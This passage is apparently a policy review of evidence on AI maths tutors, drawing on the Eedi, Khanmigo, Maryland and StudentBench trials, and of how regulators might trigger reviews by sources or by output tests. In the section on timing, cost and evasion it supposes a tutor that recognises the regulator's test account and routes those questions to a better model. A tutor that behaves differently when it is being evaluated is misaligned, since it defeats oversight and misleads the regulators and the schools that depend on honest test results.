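Researchers measure learning by testing students who no longer have the tutor's help, and their scores can then be very different. In the Eedi trial, pupils who got a question wrong and then chatted with LearnLM answered the same question correctly 93.0% of the time, according to *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*. They answered the first question of the next topic, before any new help, correctly 66.2% of the time.

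Researchers also have to choose a comparison group. Students may learn more with an AI tutor than with no help, but no more than they would with a textbook, the same exercises without AI, or a human tutor.

Most trials report the difference between groups in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread, so that people can compare tests with different scales:

effect size = (average score with the tutor − average score without it) / standard deviation of scores

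Suppose the scores on a fractions test have a standard deviation (SD) of 15 points. If pupils with a tutor average 61.5 and the others average 60, the effect is 0.1 SD, which would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) cites a review of 36 studies in which human tutoring had an average effect of 0.32 SD, which would move the same pupil to about the 63rd percentile.

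### Whether wrong answers hurt learning

The most direct way to find out whether a tutor's mistakes affect how much students learn would be to give two groups the same tutor, add mistakes to one group's version, and then test both groups without the tutor. Most trials instead compare different kinds of help, so they give only indirect evidence about the effect of mistakes.

In an early study, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) compared maths hints written by ChatGPT with ones written by human tutors, and found that learners gained about as much from either. ChatGPT made far more mistakes in maths then than current models do, so the result is mildly reassuring. But hints written in advance, unlike live replies, can be checked before students see them.

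The Eedi trial can't settle the question either. No More Marking, a company that works on school assessment, points out that the supervising tutors removed LearnLM's few errors before pupils saw them. It estimates that a pupil who used such a chatbot in every maths lesson, with about 50 messages each time, might see 12 errors in a year.

Those errors would probably do some harm. If they are most common in replies to pupils who have just made a mistake, as in the Munich statistics exam, few pupils will notice them.

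Trials may also make accuracy look less important than it is. Researchers seldom give thousands of pupils an inaccurate tutor, so the tutors they compare are mostly accurate already. If one tutor is wrong 0.5% of the time and another 1%, other differences between them will probably have more effect on learning. These trials therefore can't show that a regulator could safely ignore a high error rate.

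### Tutors that pupils rarely ask

A correct reply helps only if the pupil asks for it, thinks about it and then practises. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year randomised trial of Khanmigo in 18 middle schools in Tennessee, where pupils used it with Khan Academy's exercises during their daily remedial maths sessions. The researchers had the tutor set up to coach pupils and not give answers, but pupils often did not ask it for help.

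The programme raised maths scores by 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, or by an estimated 0.14 SD for a full year of active participation. This is about the same as the gain from Khan Academy's exercises without AI, which Asher and colleagues put at roughly 0.10 SD for a similar amount of use. These figures come from separate studies, so the AI could have helped or harmed learning slightly, but there is little sign that it added much. *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* (Barshay, 2026) reported no extra benefit over practice alone.

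Nearly all the pupils (96%) tried Khanmigo at least once. But the median pupil sent it a message on only a third of the days they practised, and in 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

This limits how much pupils could gain from better answers. Suppose a typical pupil makes mistakes in 100 sessions and asks Khanmigo for help in 17 of them. If 10% of those sessions included a wrong reply, the pupil would get a wrong reply in about two sessions and no help from the tutor in 83. Halving the error rate would improve about one session. Persuading the pupil to ask in half of the 100 sessions would add 33 sessions with help.

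Low use is common in educational software. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a rule of thumb that only about 5% of students use a product as its makers recommend. In one study of AI-only tutoring, 40–47% of students never logged in (National Student Support Accelerator, *What the evidence says and what it means for education*, 2026).

Goblins, a maths practice website with an AI tutor, may have done better. In the 2025–26 school year, 6,000 middle school pupils in Deer Valley, Arizona, had access to it. About half solved at least two problems a week, and these pupils scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end maths test than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. Accelerate, the nonprofit that commissioned the study, described this as about three extra months of learning.

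The result doesn't show that Goblins caused the gain, because pupils who are keener on maths might use it more and score higher anyway. Accelerate hopes to commission a randomised trial. The level of use is still encouraging. Jing Liu, who led the study, thinks pupils liked talking aloud to a cartoon version of their own teacher, and the tutor also worked in Spanish and six other languages. Letting teachers choose the problems may also have helped. But two problems a week is not much, and only 6% of pupils used Goblins for half an hour a week, a more common recommendation.

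### Help that replaces the pupil's work

A pupil can also use a tutor a lot and learn less. The 17% drop campaigners cited in their open letter comes from a trial in which Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some high school maths students an unrestricted chatbot. According to Asher and colleagues, a version built on GPT-4 that gave hints instead of answers removed the loss, but its users learned no more than students who practised with a textbook and notes.

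Pupils with the unrestricted chatbot did better during practice, while they had it. A test of answer quality would mark "5/6" correct even if the pupil had simply copied it. The trial therefore supports the English rule that a tutor should give hints before solutions, but it is better evidence that the rule prevents harm than that it makes pupils learn more.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar pattern in trials with 1,222 people. AI help improved their immediate performance, but they persisted less and did worse on their own afterwards.

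Other evidence points the opposite way. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates learned a new topic and wrote an essay, with or without AI. Those with AI scored 0.25 SD higher on a test, and the gain was still there a week later. They spent less time writing and more time looking for information.

Much of the difference may come from what the AI replaces. A pupil who copies the answer to a fractions problem misses the practice of solving it. A student who spends less time polishing sentences and more time reading about the subject may learn more about it. This explanation fits the results, but the trials also differed in their participants, tasks and tests.

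### Approved course material and lower grades at Maryland

The University of Maryland tested a tutor that would satisfy a retrieval rule. Its study assistant, built on GPT-4o, retrieved passages from course materials that each instructor selected. Instructors could also choose whether it explained things directly or acted as a tutor. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a trial with 2,379 undergraduates in autumn 2025. The researchers randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add the assistant to their courses.

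Among sections of the same course, students with access had final grades 0.37 SD lower than the others, enough to take a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Across all courses the drop was 0.29 SD, with weaker statistical support. Students with access also took part much less in online activities such as quizzes, discussions and assignments (0.90 SD lower). The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their families to go to university.

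The researchers suspect that the assistant displaced other ways of learning. About 73.8% of requests asked for information, explanations or solutions. Only 11.3% were for practice or test preparation, and 0.7% asked for feedback on the student's own work. Users were also more likely than non-users to say they asked their instructors fewer questions.

Talking to the assistant is unlikely to explain the whole loss. *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) reports that only about 15% of the students with access used it. If the whole loss had fallen on those students, they would have lost an average of about 0.37 / 0.15 ≈ 2.5 SD, which is implausibly large. Instructors with the assistant may have run their courses differently, which would affect everyone in the class. The loss could also be due to chance, because the researchers randomised only 30 instructors,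 and a few strict markers in one group could move the average.

Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, called the study important but questioned its headline. Maryland's provost, who had asked for the trial, told Palmer that it had not produced clear findings, and the university has held off on a wider rollout. So the trial is weak evidence that AI tutors lower grades, but better evidence that building a tutor on controlled documents doesn't ensure that students use it or benefit from it.

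### The same right answer, taught differently

Asher and colleagues came closest to holding correctness constant while changing the teaching. They recruited 400 American adults who couldn't write an equation for a simple fencing problem and gave them three practice problems. After each attempt, a quarter of them saw only the correct equation. Another quarter also read a general explanation, and a third group read an explanation of their own mistake as well, written by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. The last group chatted with a tutor running on the same model, which was given the correct equation but asked guiding questions instead of showing it.

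The tutor helped people reach a correct answer after 131 of their 206 errors (64%). On test questions similar to the practice problems, its group scored 0.24 SD higher than the two groups that read explanations. The researchers had predicted no such benefit in a plan they published in advance, which makes it less likely that they searched for a favourable result. But the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and the tutor's group did no better on two questions that went beyond the practised skills.

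The tutor's group also spent 13.3 minutes on the problems, while the others spent about seven. Some of the gain may have come from the extra time, and the comparison would have been fairer if the other groups had practised for six more minutes. The test also came straight afterwards, so it did not measure how much people remembered later. For an AI tutor meant to help pupils over a school year, the more useful finding may be that people who chatted with it were less frustrated than those who read explanations, even though their session was longer.

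A larger trial in schools also suggests that the routine around a tutor matters. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 6,000 middle school pupils. One routine had pupils keep practising until they got three answers right in a row. More pupils reached that goal, but this alone did not improve their results on a later test. When the researchers built an AI tutor into the routine, pupils did somewhat better later, mainly on the material they had practised first, but the gain was only marginally significant.

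According to FutureEd, the researchers think the AI tutor helped because it took pupils through their mistakes step by step. Pupils without it could see a worked example after a wrong answer, but they could easily skim it. The tutor's explanation of 1/2 + 1/3 and the worked example could be equally accurate, and a test of the text alone might give them the same mark.

Students may need guidance as well. Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, ran two randomised experiments with an AI assistant for an econometrics course (statistics for economists) at a Chilean university. J-PAL's *Guiding College Students’ AI use Improves Learning*, a summary by the same researcher, emphasises that access alone was not enough. The Chilean assistant was specific to its course, as Maryland's was, so the contrast makes it harder to attribute either result to the course material.

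### AI tutors against human tutors

*How can we … examine the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors* (Ennion, 2025) argued that researchers paid too little attention to how AI tutors affect students' behaviour and psychology. This led to a trial in England in which Megan Ennion of the University of Cambridge compared an AI tutor with a teacher. 张 (2026) describes the trial for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师*.

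The researchers randomly assigned students aged 16 to 18 at one college to Khan Academy's AI tutor, a one-to-one session with a teacher, or a web search engine with its AI features turned off. Students then did two 20-minute rounds of hard maths problems. Both the AI and the teachers gave hints instead of answers. The researchers analysed answers from 149 students.

Students with a teacher solved the most problems and reported the largest fall in difficulty between the two rounds. Students with the AI reported putting in more effort than those with a teacher. Afterwards, 5.8% of the teacher's group felt stressed, compared with 19.2% of the AI group and 32% of those using web search. Ennion thinks the AI helped students keep going, while teachers were better at noticing confusion and frustration and adjusting to it. But students had help while they worked, so the number of problems solved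 does not measure what they could later do alone, and the one college studied may not be typical.

Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* (December 2026) reports that teaching maths with AI was fast and "largely accurate" but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026) reports that one AI tool struggled to give good feedback. The researchers said evidence for AI tutors was lacking, even though the government plans to provide them to disadvantaged pupils.

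The Eedi trial was more favourable to AI. It had 165 pupils aged 13 to 15, of whom 91 received only hints written in advance. For the other 74, the platform chose at random in each session between a human tutor and LearnLM supervised by a tutor. Pupils answered the first question of the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time after LearnLM, 60.7% after a human tutor alone, and 56.2% after a written hint.

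LearnLM's lead of 5.5 percentage points over human tutors is promising but uncertain. The plausible range is from 1.4 points in the human tutors' favour to 12.4 in LearnLM's, and the researchers put the probability that LearnLM was better at 93.6%. Google and Eedi, which ran the trial, both have an interest in the result. Some tutors also said they had learned new ways of asking questions from LearnLM, so they may have taught better in their own sessions, which would make the gap look smaller.

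When the human tutors edited LearnLM's drafts, 44.3% of the edits changed the pace and 19.5% changed the tone or persona. Correcting facts was a tiny part of what they added. If a school removed these tutors because the error rate was so low, it would also lose the people who noticed when a pupil was fed up with questions.

In summer 2026, *StudentBench* tested unsupervised AI tutors on 2,383 adults, mostly recruited from students aged 18 to 23. The participants took practice tests for the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate schools. For an hour between two tests, they worked with one of 13 AI tutors, worked with a human tutor on a video call, or watched unrelated educational videos. *StudentBench* reports that the AI tutors raised scores by 6.15 percentage points more than the videos did, or about 1.5 to 2 more right answers out of 27.

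The AI tutors' average gain was 0.58 points below the human tutors', close enough for the researchers to call the two equivalent. They also found equivalence on the maths part alone, but not on the verbal part, where the human average was higher than the pooled AI average in all three areas tested. Handshake AI, which ran and funded the study, did not include a group that only practised GRE questions for an hour. Given the Khanmigo result, much of the gain could have come from practice. The researchers also tested people only immediately after the session.

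### Expert ratings and learning gains

StudentBench is also the best available test of whether teaching experts can identify the AI tutors that teach best. In a second study, 51 experienced human tutors compared lesson plans and practice problems that different models had written for the same student. Their 2,028 comparisons showed clear differences between the models, and Anthropic's models did especially well.

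The learning gains did not follow these ratings closely. Some models that experts rated poorly still produced gains similar to those of human tutors. Six AI tutors individually met the test for equivalence with human tutoring. The cheapest of the six, Google's Gemma 4 31B, cost less than seven cents a session.

This doesn't prove that expert ratings are useless. Each AI tutor had around 170 sessions, enough to estimate its average gain to within about 2.5 points either way. The average advantage over watching videos was only about six points, so the study could easily have missed modest differences between tutors. Experts also judged the plans and problems rather than the hour of teaching. Their ratings do seem to partly reflect accuracy, because students disputed fewer answers from the models whose practice problems the experts preferred.

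Speed may explain some of the mismatch. Average reply times ranged from 1.9 seconds for GPT-5.4 mini to 31 seconds for GPT-5.5 Pro. In the maths sessions, students who got faster replies sent more messages, those who sent more messages got more practice problems right, and those who got more right gained more. These are correlations from an exploratory analysis, and the pattern wasn't significant in the verbal sessions. Still, an expert reading a transcript would probably not notice that the student had spent half the hour waiting for replies.

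Students' ratings can also mislead. In the fencing experiment, people who received explanations rated their feedback 0.45 SD more effective than people who saw only the correct equation did, but they did not reliably score higher. A regulator should therefore be wary of approving a tutor because students say it helped them.

### What it takes to measure learning

| Tutor | Students and setting | Compared with | Result | Main weakness |
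|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khanmigo | 18 middle schools, two years | Usual remedial sessions | +0.06 to 0.08 SD a year | No direct comparison with the same exercises without AI |
| Maryland's assistant | 2,379 undergraduates, one term | Courses without it | −0.37 SD in grades | Only 15% used it; 30 instructors |
| Khan Academy's AI tutor, Cambridge trial | 149 students aged 16–18, two 20-minute rounds | A teacher; web search | Teacher's group solved most | Students had help during the problems |
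| LearnLM with supervision | 165 pupils, seven weeks | A human tutor; written hints | +5.5 points over a human tutor | Humans removed errors and adjusted the pace |
| StudentBench's AI tutors | 2,383 adults, one hour | Human tutors; unrelated videos | +6.15 points over videos; equal to humans overall | No group that only practised |
| Socratic tutor | 400 adults, one session | Written explanations | +0.24 SD on practised skills | Nearly twice the time |
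| Goblins | 6,000 pupils, one school year | Pupils who used it less | +0.11 SD | Not randomised |

These effects shouldn't be ranked against one another, because a gain of a quarter of a standard deviation is much easier to achieve on three questions that students answer minutes after practising similar ones than on a national test at the end of a year.

Small effects also need large trials. For a good chance (80%) of detecting an effect, researchers need roughly this many students in each of two groups:

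students per group ≈ 16 / (effect size)²

For an effect of 0.1 SD, each group would need 1,600 students. Schools usually assign whole classes, which raises the number because classmates share a teacher and so tend to have similar scores. With classes of 25 and a correlation of 0.15 between classmates' scores, each group would need about 7,400 students. Using students' earlier test scores in the analysis would reduce this considerably, but few tutor companies could recruit even half as many.

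A trial also has to last long enough to show a benefit. Eedi describes a study of its own platform in which no benefit appeared for a year, so a six-month trial would have found none. But a long trial may produce results for an old product. The Maryland trial began in autumn 2025 with GPT-4o, and by the time its results came out in October 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra.

A company could replace a tutor's base model and keep most of its other parts, so a trial of the older version may still be informative. If Khanmigo's main problem is that pupils don't ask it for help, a more capable model probably won't fix that. If a tutor works because it makes pupils correct their own mistakes, the next model may do this just as well, but the company would have to check that it still holds back the answer.

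Between trials, a regulator could use a tutor's logs to check how often pupils ask for help after a mistake, whether they try a problem before asking, and whether they then solve a similar one on their own. A company could improve some of these figures without improving learning, for example by making pupils send a message before they can move on. Success on the similar problem is harder to inflate, as long as the company can't choose an easier one.

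## Comparing the two triggers and ways to combine them

No regulator could run a year-long trial of every tutor, and few could afford to test every tutor's answers thoroughly. A trigger is useful if it directs them to the tutors most likely to have problems. Doctors screen patients in the same way, giving many people a cheap test so that only some need an expensive scan. Like any screening test, a trigger can flag a good tutor or miss a bad one.

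### A worked example

In this invented example, schools use 100 AI tutors, and 30 of them give poor answers. A training-data trigger flags all 100, because they all run on base models trained on web text. A retrieval trigger flags the 59 tutors that draw on uncontrolled documents, including 24 that give poor answers. An output test flags 31 tutors, also including 24 that give poor answers, but the regulator has to test all 100 to find them.

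| Method | Poor tutors flagged, out of 30 | Good tutors flagged, out of 70 | Share of flagged tutors that are poor | Tutors to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data trigger | 30 | 70 | 30% | 0 |
| Retrieval trigger | 24 | 35 | 41% | 0 |
| Output test | 24 | 7 | 77% | 100 |
| Retrieval trigger, then output test on the flagged tutors | about 19 | 3 or 4 | about 85% | 59 |

The training-data trigger does not separate good tutors from poor ones, and the retrieval trigger does somewhat better. The figures for the combined method assume that the test works as well on the 59 flagged tutors as on the full 100, catching 80% of the 24 poor ones (0.8 × 24 = 19.2) and wrongly flagging 10% of the 35 good ones (0.1 × 35 = 3.5).

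Testing only those 59 saves 41 tests, but the regulator misses about 11 poor tutors instead of six. Six of the 11 go untested because they have controlled documents, and about five pass the test. The regulator therefore misses one more poor tutor for every eight or nine tests saved. Testing 59 tutors picked at random would be worse, because it would catch only about 14 poor ones.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much work a test takes. If a test covers 3,000 replies and a teacher can mark one a minute, testing all 100 tutors takes 5,000 hours, or about three people's work for a year. Testing only 59 takes 2,950 hours. This saves a little more than one salary, which seems small if five more bad tutors stay in schools. Screening by source would make more sense if there were thousands of tutors or if each test needed real pupils.

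The combined method could also catch more or fewer than 19 poor tutors. If the six that would pass the output test are the same six that have controlled documents, testing the 59 catches all 24 that testing every tutor would catch. If the test would have caught all six with controlled documents, testing the 59 catches only 18. The second case is plausible, because the Munich statistics tutor had correct solutions in its prompt and still explained some of them wrongly.

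The example also assumes that tutors with uncontrolled documents are more likely to be poor, which nobody has measured. If the retrieval trigger flagged half of the poor tutors and half of the good ones, it would be no better than picking tutors at random. Before relying on documents to decide which tutors to test, a regulator could check this assumption by testing every tutor once and comparing those with controlled documents to those without.

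### When to set targets and when to regulate management

Researchers have studied a similar choice in food safety, chemicals and pollution. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) divides a firm's activity into planning, acting and output, and sorts rules by the stage they apply to. A performance rule sets a result, such as a limit on emissions, and lets the firm choose the method. A technology rule prescribes the method. A management rule requires the firm to study its own risks and write a plan for controlling them, and often to follow that plan.

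Performance rules need results that a government can measure accurately without spending too much. Technology rules suit industries where firms use similar methods that change slowly. If results are hard to measure and firms differ, Coglianese and Lazer see a strong case for management rules.

Their framework is about what a rule requires, not which firms it covers, but it applies well to AI tutors. Testers can count factual errors fairly cheaply, so a regulator could set a maximum error rate. Learning is much more expensive to measure. Technology rules seem a bad fit, since one tutor may be a page of instructions on a rented model and another a fine-tuned model on a university's own computers, and either could change within months. A technology rule requiring every tutor to retrieve from an approved textbook would impose one design on all of them.

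Coglianese and Lazer accept measuring inputs instead of results when the inputs predict the results accurately. For example, a regulator can work out a power station's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns, without a detector on the chimney. A tutor's documents don't predict its answers nearly as well. They might help a regulator decide which tutors to test first, but they can't replace testing.

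A management rule for tutors could borrow from food safety. American meat inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which is a poor way to find bacteria. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture issued rules requiring meat and poultry firms to list the hazards at each stage of processing, identify the points where they could control them, set a limit for each point, and record what they did when they exceeded it. Inspectors can read these records and take their own samples. A tutor company could do the same for each step at which errors enter. It might set a limit on how often the search finds no relevant passage, have a teacher mark a sample of replies every week, and hold back any new version that does worse.

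This approach relies on firms knowing their own operations better than the government does. A tutor company does know its own documents and instructions better, but often not the base model it rents. Firms also have little reason to carry out an expensive plan if nobody checks. A Massachusetts law, for example, requires companies to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but doesn't require them to follow the plans. School technology already has a similar weakness, as its certification relies heavily on suppliers' own documents, according to the EDDS Institute.

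### The same argument about genetically modified crops

Governments have argued for decades over whether to regulate crops by how they are made or by their traits. *Mandatory or voluntary labeling of genetically modified foods* describes both approaches. Process-based rules require a review when developers use a technology such as genetic modification, while product-based rules depend on the plant's own risks, whatever the method. A source-based trigger resembles the process-based approach, and an output-based trigger resembles the product-based one.

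Canada is the usual example of product-based regulation. A plant needs a risk assessment there if it has a novel trait that could affect its use or safety, even if it was bred by traditional methods. The EU and Norway start from the technique used to make the plant. But *Non-safety Assessments of Genome-Edited Organisms* (Myskja and Myhr, 2020) points out that they then assess the plant itself, so their system combines the two approaches. A regulator of AI tutors could do the same by selecting tutors for review if they draw on an uncontrolled document store, then judging each one by its answers.

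Canada's trigger, however, is a new trait rather than a test score, and a breeder can often tell that a trait is new before anybody has tested the plant for harm. The nearest equivalent for tutors might be a new function, such as holding spoken conversations with six-year-olds.

Critics say process-based rules waste effort. *Scientific mistakes from the agri-food biotech critics* objects that genetically modified crops face heavy regulation while very similar crops made by other methods are exempt. It also rejects the idea that product-based rules must be lenient, since a government could demand more tests of a risky plant however its developers made it. The same reasoning applies to two tutors that run on the same model and give the same wrong explanation of common denominators. A retrieval trigger would require review of the tutor that searched the web but not of the one that had an approved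 textbook.

Process-based rules can also go out of date. The EU's rules on genetically modified organisms date from 2001, before gene editing. In July 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that organisms made with the newer techniques fell under them. In 2023 the European Commission proposed new rules for plants made with these techniques. The EU adopted them on 17 June 2026, and they will apply from 17 July 2028, ten years after the ruling.

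The new law will treat a plant with limited changes that could also have come from conventional breeding much like a conventional plant, unless it is herbicide-tolerant or insecticidal. Plants with more complex changes stay under the old rules. According to the EU Agri-Food Platform's *European Parliament adopts new rules on genomic techniques for plants* (2026), none of these plants will be allowed in organic farming. Organic rules therefore still depend on the technique, presumably because people who buy organic food care how farmers and breeders produce it.

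Because "retrieval" is also the name of a technique, a law that used the word might not clearly cover a tutor that loads a whole library into its prompt or has another AI system do the searching. A reference to any material the tutor can consult while answering would be safer.

Rules meant to regulate products can also end up regulating methods. *Plants Developed by New Genetic Modification Techniques* explains that American regulation was supposed to focus on specific risks, such as whether a plant could become a weed. In practice, most of the crops regulated by the Department of Agriculture came under its rules because of the method used to insert genes. Officials enforcing an output-based rule for tutors might similarly start to rely on documents, because documents are easier to check than answers.

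### Timing, cost and evasion

| | Training-data trigger | Retrieval trigger | Output-based trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the regulator can apply it | Before launch, if the developer discloses its sources | Before launch and after changes to the documents | Once the tutor works, and after each change to it |
| Cost to the regulator | Low, but it leaves nearly every tutor to review | Moderate, because somebody has to inspect the documents | High, because somebody has to test every tutor |
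| Burden on small firms | They can't change a rented model's training data | Heavy for firms without a library of their own | Heavy if firms pay for the tests |
| Easiest way to evade it | Disclose nothing | Approve poor documents in bulk | Tune the tutor to the test |
| Legal certainty | High if undisclosed data counts as uncontrolled | Good if the law defines "controlled" precisely | Poor for tutors near the pass mark |

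A source check comes early enough to protect the first pupils who use a tutor. Companies can also plan around it more easily, because they can find out before launch whether their documents meet the definition. With an output test, a tutor close to the pass mark could pass one week and fail the next because the sample differed. But a source check goes out of date when a teacher uploads a new file, just as a test score does when the model changes.

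A retrieval trigger would favour companies that already own a lot of teaching material. *Generation Ready*, a report for the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank (Crowley-Carbery and West, 2026), says that most start-ups, researchers and nonprofits lack the staff or legal help to assemble good educational data, label it and work out who owns the rights. Crowley-Carbery and West see England's content store as a way to remove this barrier. The Department for Education also plans an online "reading room" with findings from its AI tutoring programme, so that other companies don't have to pay for the same research.

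Output tests can be just as hard on small firms. Fifty hours of marking costs the same for a company with ten schools as for one with a thousand. *Processes for regulating genetically modified and gene edited plants* reports the opposite argument about crops, that product-based rules would cut costs and let in more developers. That works for crops because a plant without unusual traits could skip the special review. With an output-based trigger, every tutor has to be tested before the regulator knows which ones it can leave alone. Crowley-Carbery and West would solve the cost problem by having the government license outside laboratories and let every company use them for free.

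Volkswagen is the classic case of cheating on an output test. Its diesel cars could apparently detect when they were in an emissions laboratory, and on the road they produced up to 40 times as much pollution as the legal limits implied. Coglianese notes in *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (The Regulatory Review) that regulators learned of this only because a small nonprofit paid a university researcher to test two cars on the road. A dishonest tutor company could cheat with much less engineering, by recognising the regulator's account and sending that account's questions to a better model.

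A company can also pass a test honestly and still put people at risk. American car makers once designed airbags to pass a crash test that used dummies the size of an average man. The airbags protected many people but killed some children and smaller adults in minor accidents. Regulators later added dummies of other sizes. An AI tutor that does well on neatly typed questions might fail a pupil who has dyslexia or is still learning English, so testers need to include questions like theirs.

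Companies could evade source rules in a simpler way, by paying one person to approve 10,000 forum answers in an afternoon and calling the result a controlled source. To prevent this, a regulator could draw 200 documents at random and have a teacher read them. The regulator would also have to ask about fine-tuning data, since a company might remove unchecked answers from its document store and train the model on them instead.

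### Reasons to check sources whatever the scores

A tutor could explain fractions perfectly and still use material that its maker had no right to use. MacCallum and Parsons object that developers often train AI systems without crediting their sources or respecting creators' copyright. Crowley-Carbery and West point out that exam boards own the copyright in their questions, while pupils keep the rights to their answers. A company that wanted to train a tutor on marked exam papers might therefore need permission from both, however good the tutor's feedback was.

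Pupils tell tutors about their mistakes and sometimes about their lives, and nobody can learn from a tutor's answers whether the company also obtained that information lawfully or used it to train another product. Regulators can act on data practices without judging the quality of answers. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that ten AI developers changed their data practices after work by the Information Commissioner's Office. *How do our EdTech Certification criteria emerge from our work* (Atabey, Livingstone and Pothong) proposes ten certification criteria for all school technology, drawn from research on how companies treat children's data. The first is full compliance with the UK's Age Appropriate Design Code, a set of privacy rules for online services that children use.

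Williamson, Molnar and Boninger (2024) argue in *Time for a Pause* that public education is essential to democracy, so the public must be able to direct it through open, democratic institutions. They fear that companies will gain control over what schools teach. They want schools to pause adoption until rules exist, and US states to create an independent body that approves the teaching methods and programming of every digital product before schools use it and periodically afterwards. Their proposal goes further than either trigger because it covers how the software works as well as its sources and answers.

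Tuomi, in *Regulating artificial intelligence in the education domain*, a paper for the Council of Europe, objects to judging education only by predefined results. Schools pass on knowledge and skills, but they also bring children into a culture and help them become people who can act for themselves. Tests mostly measure knowledge and skills. Tuomi therefore thinks that a decision to use AI in teaching needs an accepted process for weighing its benefits and drawbacks, and that it matters who has a say in that process.

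Public control of a tutor's documents would only partly control its answers, because the tutor could still fill gaps from its training. Boards can also use this control for political ends, as in the Texas dispute over climate science.

Indigenous knowledge is the clearest example of why a controlled source may not be enough. MacCallum and Parsons write that AI systems can infringe Indigenous peoples' data sovereignty, their right to govern their own data and knowledge. They ask how a New Zealand tutor built on local data could safeguard tikanga Māori, the customs and protocols of Māori life, and cite the Māori scholar Te Hurinui Clarke on the difficulty of handling Māori knowledge respectfully. If the education ministry chose and checked the material, it would count as controlled, but the ministry may not be the right body to give permission to use it. MacCallum and Parsons think a carefully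 made collection could support Māori and Pacific learners, but that success is very unlikely because of the cost and difficulty.

These concerns are good reasons to require records of sources, but weaker reasons for a trigger that depends on whether a source is controlled. An approved textbook may contain an unlicensed photograph, and an unchecked web page may be free for anyone to use. It would be more sensible to require every tutor company to record where its material came from and what permission it has, however well its tutor scores. The base model makes this difficult, because few tutors could stay on the market if the law demanded permission for all its training text. A regulator could demand full records for the documents, fine-tuning data and pupil conversations that the company controls, and accept the developer's published summary for the base model. That would leave out much of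 the text that people are most worried about.

Norway's experience with genetically modified crops suggests that regulators also have to ask for the right information. Norwegian law requires officials to consider ethics, benefit to society and sustainability as well as safety. Myskja and Myhr describe a 2009 study of two applications to sell genetically modified plants in Norway. The companies gave useful information for judging health and environmental risks, but little that helped officials judge sustainability or social benefit. Similarly, a tutor company's accuracy report would be little help to someone checking permissions.

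### Ways to combine them

In the worked example, nobody tested the 41 tutors that use controlled documents. A regulator could give them a shorter test, using sources only to decide how deeply to test each tutor. Suppose the short test covers 300 replies, and any tutor that does badly takes the full test of 3,000. If the short test flags half of the poor tutors and a tenth of the good ones, the regulator marks about 209,000 replies and catches about 22 poor tutors. Testing only the other 59 tutors would catch three fewer. Testing all 100 in full would catch two more, but the regulator would have to mark 300,000 replies.

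The main objection is that this gives the lightest check to the tutors that pupils may trust most, which was Common Sense Media's worry about Khanmigo. A regulator could reduce the risk by fully testing a few randomly chosen tutors built on controlled documents each year. If they did no better than other tutors, the regulator would have no reason to keep the lighter test.

Approved material can also serve as an answer key. Crowley-Carbery and West suggest using England's content store as reference data for automated tests of how well a product covers the curriculum. A tutor could then draw on any source, as long as its answers agreed with the approved ones. Unlike the technology rule, this would not impose one design. But the store is open to developers, so companies could tune their tutors to it, and a tutor that correctly contradicted a mistake in the approved material would be marked down.

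Scharaschkin, who works for the English exam board AQA, proposes a two-stage check in *What medicine can teach us about regulating AI in education*. In the UK, one body approves a medicine as safe, and another, NICE, considers whether it is cost-effective for the National Health Service. Similarly, a general AI regulator could check a tutor's safety, and the Department for Education could then check whether it helps pupils learn. Products that research had shown to be valuable could carry a quality mark. A source check would fit into the first stage, alongside checks on privacy and harmful content.

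This would prevent schools from treating a safety certificate as proof that a tutor teaches well. But the comparison with medicine fails because a tutor, unlike a drug, may change during its trials.

Because trials are expensive, a regulator might require them only for tutors that reach a large number of pupils, whatever their sources. This would put the cost on the companies best able to pay, and it would exempt tutors with too few users for a trial to detect a small gain. A government already planning to introduce a tutor could choose at random which schools get it first and use the others as the comparison group.

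Thousands of pupils would have used the tutor before anyone knew whether it helped them. Shorter trials could start earlier. Crowley-Carbery and West want a permanent network of schools that try out products for six to 12 weeks at a time, with support for teachers who take part. A trial of that length can show whether pupils use a tutor and whether it gives away answers, but it is too short to detect gains as slow as those in the study of Eedi's platform.

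Regulators could also learn from faults that schools report. Tuomi proposes a register of problems observed with AI in education and how people solved them. If several schools reported the same wrong explanation of common denominators, a regulator could check which documents and base model their tutors had in common, and then test other tutors that used them. Bad answers would trigger the review, and the source records would help inspectors find the cause. But somebody would have to notice the mistake first.
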